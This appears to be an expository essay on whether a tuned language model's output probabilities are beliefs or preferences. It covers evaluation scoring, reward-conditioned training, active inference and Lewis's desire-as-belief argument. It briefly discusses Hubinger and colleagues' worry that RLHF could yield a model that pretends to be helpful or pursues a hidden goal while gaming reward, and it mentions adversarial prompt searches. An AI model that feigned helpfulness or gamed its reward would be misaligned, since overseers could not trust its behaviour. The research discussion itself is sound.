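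This supports comparing the probabilities of sentences more strongly than it supports letter scoring. A model that has to read four options and choose a label is answering a question about text, and prompts of that kind did worse. Hu and Levy also didn't test chat models, though one of their models had been trained with reinforcement learning.

Trained preferences also affect written answers. A model can lose marks for its format, or for refusing a question even if it has the information. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) scores 19 tuned models on answers they write between tags, partly because several commercial models don't provide log-probabilities. It acknowledges that this may mix regional knowledge with the ability to follow instructions. Neither log-likelihood scoring nor scoring written answers isolates knowledge, but written answers at least show what a user would receive.

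### Which comparisons are fair

Current practice varies. *UQMIA* (2026) takes the logits of the four answer letters at the start of the reply for 20 tuned models and treats the softmax over those logits as confidence. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* uses log-likelihoods for open models and written answers for closed ones. A difference between an open and a closed model on that test could therefore come from the scoring method, which can change results by far more than the usual gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

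A tester can compare a base model with its chat version by measuring how often each ranks the correct option first. Both models should get the same questions, with the order of the options rotated and the beginning of the answer supplied. The total probability of the options should be high in both models. The comparison is more reliable in arithmetic than in ethics or politics, where preference training is more likely to have favoured some options for reasons other than correctness.

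Option probabilities are not a fair way to compare a model's knowledge before and after tuning, because tuning may only have widened an existing gap between the options. Full-text log-likelihoods are even harder to compare, because tuning also changes the probability of each wording. Using options that differ in a single word, such as "arrow" and "interview", reduces this problem.

Two chat models are easier to compare by their written answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends leaving out the options and having another model check the written answer against a reference. In its tests on two benchmarks, this method agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, whereas multiple-choice scores agreed poorly. When options are given, a model can often pick the right one without seeing the question. No correction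 to the scores can fix this problem, but leaving out the options avoids it.

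## Training that keeps the preference in the input

Reinforcement learning and DPO build a preference into a network's weights, where it mixes with what the network has learned about text. Developers can instead keep the preference in the input by labeling each text with its score. They train the network by ordinary prediction on label and text together, so it learns p(text | score), and supply a high score when they want a good text.

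### From returns to control tokens

In 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning, in which a network takes the desired return as an input and predicts the action. Most recorded behaviour is poor, but a network trained this way can still learn from it. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) points out that actions with a mediocre return are perfect examples of how to get that return.

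Decision Transformer (2021) does this with the kind of network used in language models. The network reads the states and actions so far, plus the return still to come, and predicts the next action. Usually, the operator chooses a target return at the start and the program subtracts each reward from that target as it arrives (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022, *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*).

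Language models can use labels in the same way. CTRL, also from 2019, was trained on documents that began with a control code for their source, such as a web address or a Reddit forum. Quark samples texts from a model, sorts them into bands by reward, and trains the model to predict each text after a token for its band. It then generates new text using the token for the top band. SteerLM labels responses with scores for several attributes, such as helpfulness and humour, and lets the user set each score.

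Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels from the start of pretraining. A program scored each sentence, or each line of code, on how well it avoided toxicity, personal information or violations of a Python style guide. It put a "good" token before text that scored at or above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

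When asked for "good" text, the model trained on toxicity labels produced samples with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. Korbak and colleagues also tried four other ways of using the scores, and measured general ability by how closely a model's predictions matched GPT-3's. None of the four beat the labels on both the score and general ability in any of the three tasks. Discarding low-scoring documents gave better code style than the labels did but reduced general ability more, presumably because the model could no longer learn from the discarded text.

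Reward-weighted regression, one of the weaker methods, multiplies the log loss on each segment by exp(r/β). Its optimum is the KL-regularised optimum with the corpus as the reference model. But it improved the scores only slightly and substantially reduced general ability, so a method's optimum doesn't tell us how well it will work in practice.

Models did better when feedback started earlier. On personal information, where lower is better, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 when feedback began halfway through, and 0.0023 when it began in the last tenth. These comparisons are with supervised fine-tuning, and they don't show that labels beat well-tuned RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because they couldn't get competitive results. The labels also didn't make the models safe against an adversary. Over ten rounds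 of searching for harmful prompts, the scores kept getting worse, though they stayed much better than the ordinary model's on toxicity and personal information.

### Recovering the prediction without a label

By Bayes' rule, asking for "good" gives

p(y | good) = p(y) × p(good | y) / p(good).

This reweights the prior p(y) just as KL-regularised training does, with log p(good | y) in place of r(y)/β. But a network trained on labels also learns p(y | bad), so we can get the prior back by averaging:

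p(y) = p(good) × p(y | good) + p(bad) × p(y | bad).

The earlier claims A and B have prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose raters label A good 10% of the time and B good 74% of the time.

| Label | Probability of label | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Bad | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Average over labels | | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The "good" row matches the earlier KL-regularised example, in which B earned 1 more than A and β was 0.5, because the log ratio of the approval chances, ln(0.74/0.10), is 2, the same as 1/0.5. We can't separate the prior from the preference using the 0.24 alone, but we can get both from the labelled network. The prior for A is 0.70, and the chance that raters approve of A is 0.29 × 0.24/0.70 = 0.10. The recovered prior is still only the claim's frequency in the corpus.

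The averaging needs the probability of each label. Korbak and colleagues trained their network to predict the labels as well as the text, so it can provide these probabilities. The probabilities must be updated as the text unfolds. Once claim A has appeared, the probability that its label was "good" falls from 0.29 to 0.10, so averaging the predictions for the next words with the old weights would give the wrong result. If each sentence has its own label, a text of 20 sentences has about a million possible label sequences to average over. Sampling is much easier, since the network can generate the labels along with the text and a program can delete them.

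Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, provide some evidence that labels leave ordinary prediction intact. They had a language model grade documents and put one of five quality labels, from low to high, before each one. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with labels on its mathematics and code documents averaged 48.7 on a set of benchmarks, against 43.1 for ordinary training. In a related experiment, they continued training an existing model with labels, and its scores without the label at test time were close to those of ordinary training. Benchmark scores can stay the same while probabilities change, so these scores are only a partial test of the averaging formula.

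The formula also shows why control through ordinary text can be fragile. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) considers a model trained on both Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the model must infer the source from the context, so anyone who writes a few Reddit-like sentences into the context can push it towards writing like Reddit.

Their model, Mancelle-3B, receives its labels through a separate part of the network that the text can't alter. It has 844 labels for features of the upcoming text, rather than "good" and "bad", and the researchers derived them from another model's internal states. Castillo and colleagues report that these labels steer the model more strongly than prompts or changes to internal states steer comparable open models, and that the control withstands adversarial prompts that defeat those methods. If nobody sets the labels, the model predicts them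 and uses the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. It doesn't sample them in proportion to their probabilities, so its output needn't match the average over labels.

### How far a label moves the policy

Asking for "good" once has a mild effect. In the example, it raises the share of texts that raters would approve from 29% to 59%. KL-regularised training can raise that share further by shrinking β, but a fixed set of labels has no setting like β.

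Daniel Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* gives a more extreme case. One action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the recorded agent chose them equally often. A policy that imitates only the successes picks the better action 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to just 50.005%. For a single choice like this, the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean, which here is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001. Russo also proves that exact conditioning on success never makes the policy worse.

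Conditioning on a stricter label would shift the model further toward texts that raters approve of. Suppose ten independent raters judged each text and the label recorded whether all ten approved. Conditioning on that label would have the same effect as dividing β by ten, but only about 1.5% of the texts in the example would have it.

### A label is a judgement

As with KL-regularised training, asking for "good" favours B even if B is false but reassuring. Keeping the preference in the input doesn't correct the raters' mistake, but it makes the shift towards B easier to notice, because we can compare A's probability of 0.24 under "good" with its probability of 0.70 without a label.

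*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al.) describes a general version of this problem. We can condition a predictive model only on observations, meaning things that could appear in its data. For example, we can ask for a future in which a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not for one in which the diamond is really there. The condition is still met if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. A rater's approval is also an observation, and a rater can approve a text that isn't true.

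### When luck earns the score

In a random environment, a high return can come from a good action or from luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a gambling task with three actions, which the recorded agent chose equally often. One action always earns 1. The other two are gambles, and one of them earns 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5.

If we ask for a return of 1, Bayes' rule gives the safe action a probability of 2/3 and this gamble 1/3, because the gamble succeeds half as often. The resulting policy earns −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17 on average, although the safe action always earns 1. More data only makes the network predict these proportions more accurately. This is the same wishful thinking as in the earlier unreliable-tool example.

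The result can be even worse if the target is too high. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action always earns slightly less than 1, say 0.99, and another earns 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Only the second action can earn exactly 1, so a policy conditioned on a target of 1 always chooses it and earns 0.01 on average.

Lowering the target to 0.99 fixes that case, but sometimes no target works. Suppose a good action wins 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time, but the recorded agent chose the good action on only 1% of attempts. Half of the wins then came from the bad action. A policy conditioned on winning will choose each action half the time and win 50% of the time, while always choosing the good action would win 99% of the time.

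Paster and colleagues propose labelling each attempt with the average return of its group instead of its own return. Their method forms the groups so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help to predict the environment's random responses. In the gambling task, the losing and winning gambles should end up together with a label of −2.5, so asking for a return of 1 selects only the safe action. The method earned the maximum of 1.0 on this task, against −0.02 for Decision Transformer. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, it scored 0.81 against 0.57.

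Such luck does not arise when a language model writes a single response. In a conversation or a task with tools, however, a label on the whole exchange also credits the model for a helpful user or a tool that happened to work.

### Asking for more than the data contain

Conditioning on a label is reliable only if the network has seen enough examples of it. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes policies whose performance follows the requested return up to about the highest return in the data and then falls sharply. Requesting a return higher than any in the data forces the network to extrapolate, and the training loss never measured its predictions for such requests.

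Even achievable scores can be too rare in the data to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that conditioning finds the best policy if data are unlimited, nothing is random after the start, the operator asks for the best possible score, and the data include attempts that achieved it. But the number of attempts required can grow exponentially with the task's length, because few attempts get every step right. Methods that learn Q-values can instead combine the good parts of different attempts.

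"Good" and "bad" labels avoid extrapolation because both are common in training. However, they let the user ask for an output above the threshold without specifying how far above.

### Whether a tuned model is still a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues apply conditioning to pretrained language models in general. They propose treating such a model as a predictor of the data that people would collect from the world. Given a prompt, the model infers what the world would have to be like for that text to appear in the data, then predicts what would come next. They consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models, partly because prediction is a much simpler goal to specify than satisfying human preferences.

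Hubinger and colleagues are less sure that this describes models tuned with reinforcement learning, and call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis plausible but uncertain. A pretrained network may be able to predict how people pursue goals, and RLHF could repurpose that ability to choose the network's own outputs. RLHF also has to store the condition in the weights, whereas a prompt supplies it directly. If the condition is complicated, training might more easily find a network that pursues some simple goal and works out what earns reward as a means to it. They suggest mixing ordinary pretraining into RLHF, or using a KL penalty, so that the network must remain able to predict text in general.

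Hubinger and colleagues note that even if the hypothesis is true, training for helpfulness could condition the model on either "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both fit the rewards. To make the condition clearer, they suggest asking people how likely an output is to have a specific property and using the log of that probability as the reward, as in the earlier example of inoffensive text.

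A "good" label has the same ambiguity. The user supplies the word, but the network must still learn from examples what distinguishes good text from bad. Hubinger and colleagues like the control that Decision Transformers give over the level of reward, but warn that careless users could request far more reward than the model can deliver. They also see no particular reason to expect a pretrained model's safety properties to survive supervised training on data unlike its pretraining data. This concern applies less to models that have labels from the start of pretraining, because predicting labelled text is their original task.

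## Goals as prior beliefs in active inference

A network trained on labelled text gets its goal from the user, as a token in the input. In active inference, a theory of brain function that Karl Friston and other neuroscientists developed, the goal is part of the agent's own predictions. The agent assigns high prior probability to the observations it wants and acts to bring them about. Critics object that calling such a prior a belief hides the fact that it is a desire.

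### Free energy

A generative model is a joint distribution p(o, s) over observations o and the hidden states of the world s that cause them. The agent receives o and must infer s, so it keeps an estimate q(s). Variational free energy measures how badly the estimate and the model fit the observation:

F = average over q of [log q(s) − log p(o, s)] = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s|o)) − log p(o)

The KL term is zero when q is the exact Bayesian posterior. The other term, −log p(o), is the surprise of the observation, and F is never below it. Perception lowers F by changing q, and action lowers it by changing what the agent observes. Suppose a rat's model gives feeling full a probability of 0.95 and feeling hungry 0.05. Hunger then has a surprise of 3.00, and eating lowers the surprise to 0.05.

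This calculation needs an observation that has already arrived. To choose between actions, the agent uses expected free energy, G, which averages over the observations it predicts for each action. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, split it into a goal term and an information term. For a single action a,

−G(a) = average of log p̃(o) + average of KL(q(s|o, a) ‖ q(s|a)).

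Here p̃(o) is the prior over observations that represents the agent's preferences. To compare the theory with reinforcement learning, Millidge and colleagues set p̃(o) proportional to exp(r(o)), where r is the reward. The second term is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects the observation to change its estimate of the hidden state. If the agent has no prior bias towards any action, it picks each one with probability proportional to exp(−G(a)).

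For example, a rat can press one of two levers. The familiar lever always delivers one pellet. The new lever either always delivers two pellets or never delivers any, and the rat gives a probability of 0.4 to it always delivering two. If each pellet has a reward of 1, p̃ is 0.09 for no pellets, 0.24 for one and 0.67 for two.

| | Familiar lever | New lever |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.0 | 0.8 |
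| Goal term | −1.408 | −1.608 |
| Information term | 0 | 0.673 |
| Total (−G) | −1.408 | −0.935 |
| Probability of pressing it | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The rat expects less food from the new lever but favours it because one press will reveal the setting. If food mattered ten times as much, the gap in the goal term would grow from 0.2 to 2, the information term would stay at 0.673, and the rat would press the familiar lever 79% of the time.

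Expected free energy also splits into risk and ambiguity. Risk is KL(q(o|a) ‖ p̃(o)), the mismatch between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observation remains once the state is known. Ambiguity is zero for both levers, so here G equals the risk.

Risk is lowest when the outcome probabilities match p̃, even if another option gives more reward. Suppose a third lever has an unknown setting that makes it give two pellets, one or none, and the rat assigns these settings probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These match p̃, so the lever's G is 0. A lever that is certain to give two pellets has a G of 0.408, so the rat would prefer the third lever, which gives fewer pellets on average and never more than two. A goal written as a probability distribution is therefore not quite the same as a reward to maximise.

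### Prior or likelihood

Control as inference, the framework from Levine's tutorial, puts the goal in the likelihood of an optimality variable, exp(r/β), so the agent's model of the world stays as accurate as the agent can make it. Active inference instead puts the goal in the prior over observations, without an extra variable.

Millidge and colleagues show that agents built on the two frameworks then explore differently. With β = 1 and equal priors, a control-as-inference agent compares only the levers' average rewards, so it presses the new lever 45% of the time. It tries unfamiliar actions at random, whereas an active inference agent seeks out the informative ones. When states are hidden, the control-as-inference agent also favours states that produce predictable observations, but this doesn't affect its choice between these two levers.

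Millidge and colleagues also tried a hybrid that encodes the goal in the probability of an observation given the state, p̃(o|s). If the log of that probability is the reward, the hybrid's objective is identical to that of control as inference in a fully observed world. However, the model no longer has a separate, accurate account of which observations each state produces, which they describe as losing a degree of freedom.

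The information term depends on how G is defined, not only on treating a goal as a prior. If we replace q(s|a) in the definition with q(s|o, a), the estimate after the observation, the information term disappears and only the goal term is left. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) also traces this difference to the choice of objective. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from optimal control with hidden states and derives a formulation equivalent to active inference, so we can reach much the same mathematics without first describing goals as beliefs.

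Control as inference treats exp(reward) as a likelihood of success, while active inference normalises it and treats it as a prior belief about observations. This prior still behaves like a preference, because it changes with what the rat likes and not with evidence. If the rat came to like pellets twice as much, p̃ for two pellets would rise from 0.67 to 0.87 even though the levers hadn't changed, so 0.87 is not the rat's credence that two pellets are coming. In the Bayesian reading by Korbak and colleagues, KL-regularised fine-tuning follows control as inference, since the reward enters through the likelihood and doesn't change the prior.

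### The charge of conflation

If a goal is a prediction, a hungry animal seems to be predicting something false. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, raise this objection to predictive processing, the wider family of theories in which the brain works by reducing its prediction errors. In the version they criticise, a hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it will, and it predicts this because it expects its hunger to end. Similarly, when a person reaches for a mug, the brain predicts that the hand is already there, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction comes true.

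They object that one state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be on the mug. To protect the false prediction from correction, the agent has to lower the precision of the incoming evidence, which is its weight relative to the prediction. Suppose the prediction is a hunger level of 0, the body's signals indicate 10, and the prediction has nine times the precision. The combined estimate is 1, so the animal hardly registers that it is hungry. A prediction with enough weight to act as a desire can therefore no longer serve as a belief that responds to evidence.

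Yet people can watch their hand move and correct its path if something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but think this evidence shows that at least one does. They also cite addiction, in which people can feel strongly compelled to take a drug they expect not to enjoy.

Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, raised a related difficulty, the dark room problem. If an animal only wants to avoid prediction errors, why doesn't it find a dark, silent room and stay there? Klein argues that the solutions offered within predictive architectures are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. In a note, he takes up a colleague's point about the common view that we perceive the brain's best current prediction. Taken literally, this view implies that we act because we hallucinate the goal, which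 he calls absurd. He thinks predicting actions instead of states would avoid this, since the animal could then correctly represent both its problem and its progress.

Agents also predict things they don't want. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describe someone who is going out for the evening, predicts that she will drink too much, and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions cause the actions that fulfil them, her prediction should make her drink more. An account with separate beliefs and desires can easily explain her request, since she believes she will drink too much and wants not to.

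### Replies from both directions

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) defend treating goals and beliefs as a single kind of state. They argue that useful predictions have to be optimistic. An animal may keep expecting adequate blood glucose throughout a famine, and this expectation drives it to forage. They see "no essential difference" between goals and beliefs, only differences in precision, which can change. A child who expects to excel at maths but does badly may revise that expectation, so something goal-like becomes belief-like. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations have temporarily become more precise than expectations about the body.

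Sun and Firestone reply that calling a prediction "optimistic" already presupposes desire. A feast is an optimistic prediction for most people, but an ascetic's might be a day of solitary meditation, because she wants different things. A defender could avoid this circularity by saying that the priors are built in or learned and that "optimistic" is only our description of them. But this does not explain the woman who expects to drink too much. Her prediction may be confident, so some other feature must determine that she acts against it.

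Andy Clark's *Beyond desire?* (2019) argues that desires are webs of prior "beliefs", some of which are positioned to bring about action, and that a single construct plays the roles of both belief and desire. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, explain that these predictions are counterfactual, meaning they concern what the agent would observe if it acted in a certain way. This makes the agent seem less deluded, since "If I press the lever, I'll be full" can be true of a hungry rat. But it can also be true of a rat that has no interest in food, so the conditional alone doesn't explain why only the hungry rat presses. Clark explains the difference by the weight each prediction gets. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, also consider a reply based on the idea that the brain prioritises certain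 predictions.

Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer took a different view in 2022. According to Junker and colleagues, they argue that some terms in expected free energy function as desires, so an organism can still have desires in the ordinary sense even if the free energy principle describes it correctly. On this view, the models keep beliefs and desires separate, whatever their designers call the parts.

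Junker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at how modellers build these agents. Standard versions store the probabilities of observations given states in one matrix, A, the probabilities of moving between states in another, B, and preferred outcomes in a third, C. An agent that prefers to see red may explore a world that contains only blue. It updates A and correctly comes to expect blue, so it has no false belief about the colour of its world, even though C still favours red.

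### Mathematics or labels?

For models that use expected free energy, the dispute is mostly about labels. The rat gives two pellets a probability of 0.4 if it presses the new lever, and p̃ gives them 0.67. Renaming p̃ "preference" changes none of the numbers in the table. But if we merge the two distributions, so that the rat predicts p̃ whichever lever it presses, the risk is zero for both levers and the goal no longer favours either.

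The vocabulary has nonetheless caused confusion. Junker and colleagues point out that "belief" in this literature is a technical term for any probability distribution, but they also quote a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston that presents the theory as replacing value with prior belief. Current models still distinguish the two. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) has an ordinary observation model, p(y|s), and a separate distribution of preferred observations, p′(y), which it calls "prior preferences". It uses "prior beliefs" for the distribution over actions.

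Critics of the version with a single prediction object to its mechanism rather than its wording. A system with only one estimate of the hand's position can't store both where the hand is and where it should be. Evidence about how people correct a reach while it is under way therefore counts against this version, but not against expected free energy.

Keeping preferences in a separate matrix, C, isn't enough either if experience changes C in the same way as the other matrices. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Sajid and colleagues (2021) in which an agent learns its preferences by Bayesian updating, so it comes to prefer whatever it observes most. C then records how often the agent has observed each outcome, and these frequencies make reasonable forecasts but bad goals. Suppose the agent starts with one count each for reaching the goal and hitting an obstacle, then reaches the goal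 10 times and hits obstacles 30 times. Its prior preference for obstacles is now 31/42, or 0.74. In the simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek them out.

Junker and colleagues retell Klein's example of what goes wrong when a rule bases preferences on counts of past observations. Someone who has always drunk tap water when thirsty learns that the supply is contaminated. She should stop wanting it at once, but under this rule she would still prefer it until she had gone without it for years.

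## Whether one state can be both belief and desire

An active inference agent stores its forecasts and its preferences separately, but a tuned language model gives each answer a single probability. That number could be both a belief and a desire if wanting something were just believing it is good. The philosopher David Lewis argued that a rational agent's desires can't work this way. His proof doesn't apply directly to a tuned model's probabilities, but a simpler example shows that they aren't degrees of belief that an answer is good.

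### Lewis's argument

In the eighteenth century, David Hume treated beliefs and desires as separate. On the Humean view, as Bradley and List (2008) describe it in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, a belief captures how much weight a proposition has in the agent's representation of the world. A desire captures how much the agent prefers the proposition to be true, and it motivates her to act. Anti-Humeans reply that believing something to be good can be enough to make a person want it.

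Lewis, in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, defended Hume against one version of this reply. He wrote it as an equation:

V(A) = P(A is good)

Here V(A) is how much the agent desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is her credence. The equation must hold for every proposition A and continue to hold as she learns new things.

Lewis used Jeffrey's decision theory, in which V(A) is the average desirability of the ways A could be true, weighted by their probability given A. Learning A rules out only cases in which A is false, and those cases were never part of the average. So if the desirability of each complete possibility stays fixed, learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. By the equation, it must also leave the credence that A is good unchanged:

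P(A is good | A) = P(A is good)

This means that A and "A is good" must be independent. Suppose A is "the town will build the bridge". An agent has a credence of 0.5 in A and 0.5 in "building the bridge would be good", and treats the two as independent. A councillor she trusts then tells her that the town will build the bridge, or building it would be good, or both. This rules out the possibility that the town won't build the bridge and building it wouldn't be good, so she scales up her credences in the other three possibilities.

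| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, and it is good | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Bridge, and it is not good | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| No bridge, but it would be good | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| No bridge, and it would not be good | 0.25 | 0 |
| Credence that the bridge is good | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Same credence, given that the town builds it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows now differ, so the independence that the equation requires has gone.

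Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, reach the contradiction with a shorter argument. The councillor's remark doesn't rule out any case in which the town builds the bridge, so V(A) stays at 0.5. But the credence that the bridge is good rises to 0.667, so the equation fails. To avoid this, the agent would have to be certain from the start that anything that isn't good is true, which is absurd.

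The proof allows desires to match beliefs about goodness at a single moment. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, suggests the worry is that such a match would be fragile, since even the smallest piece of new information could destroy it.

### Ways out

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces the credence that A is good with the goodness the agent expects if A is true:

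V(A) = Σ_g g × P(the world is good to degree g | A)

If a good bridge has goodness 1 and a bad one 0, the expected goodness of building it is 0.5 both before and after the councillor's remark. This avoids the contradiction but makes the claim much weaker. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, point out that Broome's equation is just Jeffrey's formula rewritten. A Humean can accept it and add that people's desires determine how good each world is, without having to treat desires as beliefs.

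In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) keep Lewis's equation but let the meaning of "good" depend on the agent's state of mind, much as the meaning of "I" depends on the speaker. If "the bridge is good" means "I approve of the bridge", it can express a different proposition after the agent's attitudes change. Her credence in the old proposition is 0.667, but her credence in the new one could still be 0.5.

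Lewis thought this was too easy. If we can choose a new proposition for each state of mind, one will nearly always have the right probability. (The earlier objection to reading logits as Q-values was similar, because for any softmax policy we can define a reward that makes it optimal.) Hájek and Pettit answer that some established ethical theories already make "good" or "right" depend on the agent. On one such theory, the right option maximises expected goodness according to the agent's own credences, so new evidence can change which option is right for her.

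Hájek and Pettit's account has trouble with disagreement. If I call the bridge good and you deny it, then on their account we have each reported our own attitude, and both reports can be true. They reply that people may assume they are similar enough for a difference in attitude to be a sign that someone has made a mistake, which would give them something to argue about.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject the assumption that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged, which they call Invariance. In Jeffrey's theory, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, so a proposition that is already certain has a desirability of zero. Suppose surviving the day is worth 100 more than dying. At a 50% chance of survival, the news that you will survive has a desirability of 50. At a 99% chance, it has a desirability of 1, and the news that you will die has a desirability of −99. The desirability of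 surviving therefore approaches zero as survival becomes more certain, even though you still prefer it to dying just as strongly.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, accepts Invariance for the sake of argument but thinks the proof is unsound. Campbell derives from Lewis's principles that the credence that A is good must equal the credence, given A, that a good state of affairs obtains. Learning A can't change a credence that already supposes A, so the credence that A is good would automatically be independent of A. On this view, the table should not list "the bridge is good" as a possibility separate from A.

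This probably just moves the problem. If "the bridge is good" is an ordinary proposition with a fixed content, the councillor's remark still raises its probability to 0.667, while the credence in H given A stays at 0.5. Campbell also acknowledges Lewis's earlier argument against the existence of propositions whose probabilities always match a conditional probability. He calls it controversial and notes that it differs from the one he is attacking.

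*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (Byrne and Hájek, 1997) suggests switching to causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by what would happen if A were true instead of by their probability given A. Williams shows that the contradiction returns under common versions of that theory, for instance when an agent knows the objective chances. He thinks the most doubtful assumption is that every possible Bayesian update leaves the agent in a coherent state. It isn't obvious that someone can learn a bare fact while keeping all her views about what is good.

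### Two answers that are both certainly good

Bradley and Stefánsson also have an argument against the equation that doesn't depend on learning anything. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and the same goes for Bob. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one. But if desire equals credence in goodness, your credence that saving both is good has to be about twice your credence that saving Ann is good, which is impossible if you are almost certain about Ann. With six friends in the water, your credence that saving any one of them is good could be no more than about 1/6.

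An even simpler problem is that good answers share the tuned model's probability, so an answer's probability can differ from the credence that it is good. Suppose a prompt asks for a prime number between 4 and 10, and a checker gives a reward of 1 for 5 or 7 and 0 for anything else. If the reference model gives all ten digits equal probability and β is 0.1, the best policy gives 5 and 7 a probability of just under 0.5 each. Someone who knows which digits are prime would have a credence of 1 that each answer is good. If the prompt instead asks for any one-digit prime, 2 and 3 also qualify, and the probability of 5 falls to about 0.25, although 5 is still just as good an answer.

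Without a KL penalty, the policy could also give 5 a probability of 1 and 7 a probability of 0, and still get the highest possible reward. An answer's probability therefore depends on how many good alternatives there are and, in this case, on accidents of training, so it can't be a credence that the answer is good.

We shouldn't use Lewis's proof to reach this conclusion, because a tuned probability isn't a Jeffrey desirability. The desirability of "the answer is 5 or 7" is an average that lies between the desirabilities of the two answers, whereas its probability is the sum of their probabilities, here almost 1. Lewis's proof also assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, and in Laubrock's base-rate test, neither the base models nor the tuned ones changed their log-odds by the amount that rule requires.

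The implicit reward is more like a desirability, because a set's implicit reward lies between those of its best and worst answers. But it gives good answers more weight than a plain average would. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities and β = 1, their combined value before subtracting the prompt's constant is 0.62, while Jeffrey's formula gives 0.5. The difference disappears only as β becomes very large.

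The implicit reward also violates Invariance, much as the desirability of surviving the day does. In the same example, the better answer has an implicit reward of 0.38 when its reference probability is 0.5, but only 0.006 when that probability is 0.99. An answer that raters value highly can therefore have an implicit reward near zero because the reference model was already almost certain to give it.

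### A separate score for each answer

Developers could keep answers from competing by scoring each one separately between 0 and 1, as a reward model with a bounded output does. The answers 5 and 7 could then both score 1. But it would still be hard to treat such a score as both a credence that the answer is good and a measure of how desirable it is.

Russell and Hawthorne object that the equation equates how good something is with how likely it is to be good. Their example is a box that probably holds a pair of socks but might hold a deadly python. If the socks are worth 1, the python is worth −1,000, and the chance of the python is 1%, the box is 99% likely to be good, but its expected value is −9.01. Similarly, an answer that is usually helpful but occasionally disastrous would have a high probability of being good, even though its desirability should be low.

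Lewis's proof would also apply again if the score had to match both quantities after every update. In the bridge example, the score would have to stay at 0.5 to match the desirability and rise to 0.667 to match the credence.

Allowing degrees of goodness doesn't automatically help, because Lewis's result extends to them, as Williams notes. Russell and Hawthorne consider the plausible principle that if you learn that A has value x, you should desire A to degree x. Suppose you learn that Box A holds $10, that Box B holds $20, and that you will get both. By this principle, getting Box A should have a desirability of 10 and getting Box B a desirability of 20. But you are already certain of getting both, so Jeffrey's formula averages over the same possibilities in each case and gives both the desirability of getting $30. A model that scored each of two points in a reply by the expected quality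 of the whole reply would likewise give them the same score once it was certain to make both.

Broome's version avoids these contradictions if the score is the expected goodness of the outcome given the answer. But then a score of 0.5 could mean that the answer is certain to be mediocre, or that it has an even chance of being perfect or useless, so we can't infer the model's credences from the score alone.

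### Direction of fit

Lewis's equation concerns whether the strength of a desire can match the strength of a belief. Two separate states could match perfectly, as two accurate thermometers do, so we also need to ask what makes a state a belief or a desire.

Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) contains an influential example. A man goes shopping with a list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. Suppose the man has butter on his list but buys margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and changing the list wouldn't correct it. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, like the detective's record, while a desire sets out how the world should be, like the shopping list.

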